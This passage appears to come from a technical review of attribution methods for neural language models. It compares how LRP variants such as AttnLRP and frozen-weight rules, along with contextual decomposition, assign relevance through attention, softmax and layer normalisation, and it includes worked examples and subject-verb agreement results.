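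*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) nevertheless uses RelP, with the same halved product in gated layers, to examine how consistent and specific such groups of components are.

### Attention weights and values

Researchers disagree about which of two rules to apply to the product of an attention weight and a value. Ali and colleagues (2022) proposed holding the weights constant, so that all the relevance goes to the values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is the same as the signal-take-all rule. Achtibat and colleagues (2024) introduced AttnLRP, which uses the equal split. They object that holding the weights constant leaves out of the explanation what determined which tokens the model attended to.

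Suppose a position attends to two tokens with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 0.5 and −0.4. The output is $0.40 - 0.08 = 0.32$. With frozen weights, the values get all the relevance, 0.40 and −0.08. AttnLRP splits each product's relevance equally between the value and its weight, so the values get 0.20 and −0.04, and the weights get the same amounts.

The weights' relevance then has to pass through the softmax. If $Z_i$ is the score that the softmax turns into the weight $A_i$, and $R_{A_i}$ is the relevance of that weight, AttnLRP gives the score

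$$
R_{Z_i} = Z_i\Bigl(R_{A_i} - A_i\sum_k R_{A_k}\Bigr).
$$

This is gradient times input for the softmax. Scores of 1.386 and 0 produce the weights in the example, and they get relevances of 0.10 and 0. The weights had a total relevance of 0.16, so 0.06 is lost. Arras and colleagues defend the loss by comparing it to an intercept's share, since a softmax has a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero. The half-open sigmoid has the same problem.

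Adding the same constant to every score also changes how the relevance is divided, even though it has no effect on the model. Scores of 0.693 and −0.693 give the same two weights as before, but each score now gets a relevance of 0.05. Finally, AttnLRP divides each score's relevance equally between the query and the key.

A Shapley calculation with a different reference avoids this dependence at the product. If an absent weight is set to 0.5, as in uniform attention over two tokens, and an absent value is set to zero, the weights get 0.075 and 0.06, and the values get 0.325 and −0.14. The second weight gets positive credit because it is below 0.5, which makes a negative contribution smaller in size. The published comparisons don't include this option.

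In the largest of these comparisons, Arras and colleagues used about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences in which at least one noun of the opposite grammatical number stands between the subject and the verb. They divided the difference in score between the singular and plural verb forms among the tokens, and counted how often the subject was one of the two most relevant tokens. The figures are percentages of only those sentences that the model got right.

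| Model | Weights frozen | AttnLRP | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 68.8 | 77.5 | 29.2 | 8.0 |
| BERT-large | 56.0 | 64.1 | 21.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | 73.8 | 70.5 | 26.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3 | 77.9 | 32.1 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69.0 | 88.4 | 36.5 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 37.7 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP does better than the version with frozen attention weights on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues say they can't yet explain why. The gap is widest on Llama, the only one of the three model families with gated feed-forward layers. Arras and colleagues don't say how the frozen-weight version treats those gates, so the gates could account for part of the gap. The gates can't be the whole explanation, because AttnLRP also does better on BERT, which has none.

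The equal split's success at finding subjects is somewhat surprising, since that test favours methods that follow content. The structure of attention may help. In an LSTM, the current word helps set the forget gate, so credit for the gate moves away from the stored word. In attention, a token's weight depends partly on its own key, so some of the credit for the weight returns to the token that supplied the value.

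*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion. On BERT models for film reviews, freezing the weights matched leave-one-out more closely than AttnLRP did. Freezing helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in the early ones. AttnLRP did better, however, in tests that delete or insert many tokens in order of relevance.

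The leave-one-out result is roughly as expected, because removing a token removes the whole product of its weight and value, and frozen weights credit that whole product to the token. AttnLRP credits part of it to the query at the position attending to the token. Leave-one-out also credits each token with its full interaction with the others, so agreement with it doesn't show that a method divides the output correctly.

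You and colleagues also show that the equal split's dependence on the order of multiplication matters in practice. Transformers that use linear attention, which has no softmax, can compute $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the matrices of queries, keys and values. Both orders give the same output, but the second is faster for long texts. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the two orders gave AttnLRP scores that were not fully correlated, so reordering the multiplication for speed would change the explanations but not the predictions.

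Software may make the choice of rule less visible. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which defines rules for basic operations such as addition and multiplication, so any architecture built from those operations can use them without new rules for each type of layer. But MambaLRP's results depend on treating two multiplications differently. It freezes the gate in the recurrence and halves the relevance at the output, and a single rule for every multiplication could not reproduce both treatments. AttnLRP's rules are already used for more than explanation. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses them to score tokens while a model is running, and leaves out the intercepts' share.

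### Contextual decomposition with attention

The forward methods must handle the same products. In 2021, Kersten and colleagues extended GCD to the Single Headed Attention RNN, Merity's network combining LSTM layers with one attention layer. They needed new rules for two operations. Both rules apply the operation to the focal part β alone and assign the remainder to γ.

For the softmax, the focal part of the attention weights is therefore $\mathrm{softmax}(\beta)$. This part always sums to 1, however little the focal phrase contributed, so the context's parts sum to zero. If the phrase contributed nothing to the scores of ten positions, it would still get a weight of 0.1 at each.

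Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale $\alpha$ and a learned shift $\delta$. The rule is

$$
\beta' = \mathrm{LN}(\beta) - \delta, \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{LN}(\beta+\gamma) - \mathrm{LN}(\beta) + \delta .
$$

Normalising the focal part by its own standard deviation discards its size. Take a layer with two units whose total values are 1 and 3, of which the focal phrase contributes 0.02 and −0.02. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, the normalised totals are −1 and 1. The rule makes the focal part 1 and −1, which leaves −2 and 2 for the context. A focal part a hundred times larger would get the same result. Using the standard deviation of the whole vector, as LRP does, would leave the focal part at 0.02 and −0.02.

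To test the attributions, Kersten and colleagues devised the subject attribution task. For each sentence, they compute how much the subject contributes to the scores of the correct and incorrect verb forms. The attribution counts as correct if the subject contributes more to the correct form. They trained an attention model and a plain two-layer LSTM on English Wikipedia text, and another pair on Dutch. In the table, the figures in brackets are the percentages of correct attributions, and the others are the percentages of correct verbs.

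| Sentences | Subject | With attention | Plain LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, "The boy greets" | singular | 94.0 (93.3) | 92.7 (93.3) |
| English, "The boys greet" | plural | 99.3 (11.7) | 96.3 (35.7) |
| English, two plural clauses joined by "and" | plural | 99.3 (10.7) | 98.8 (90.5) |
| Dutch, simple | singular | 92.1 (77.8) | 99.2 (65.4) |
| Dutch, simple | plural | 94.0 (25.9) | 94.4 (58.6) |

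The English attention model almost always chooses the right verb after a plural subject, but the subject contributes more to that verb than to the wrong one in only 11.7% of simple sentences. The figure for the LSTM is 35.7%, which is also worse than guessing. Kersten and colleagues note that their models' accuracy shows no sign of the singular default that Jumelet and colleagues found, and they do not identify the cause.

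A score of 11.7% means that the subject's contribution favours the singular verb in 88.3% of sentences with a plural subject. With a singular subject, it does so in 93.3%. The attribution therefore hardly responds to the noun's number, although the model's predictions depend on it. The model could be the cause, if the evidence for the plural arises mainly from interactions that GCD assigns to the context. The method could also be the cause, if β includes something unrelated to the noun, such as a product of intercepts or the weight that the softmax rule gives any focal phrase.

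The new softmax and normalisation rules can't be the only cause, because the plain LSTM has neither operation and also scores below 50%. That score is hard to reconcile with the result of Jumelet and colleagues, who used GCD on an LSTM of the same size and found that a plural subject's contribution favoured the correct verb in every simple sentence. The two networks were trained separately, and the software's treatment of intercepts may have changed between the two studies.

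Kersten and colleagues suggest comparing their scores with those of SHAP and integrated gradients. A simpler check would apply the same method to pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number. Subtracting the attributions for "boy" from those for "boys" would cancel any constant preference for the singular. If the difference favoured the plural verb, the low scores would reflect that preference rather than a failure to use the noun.
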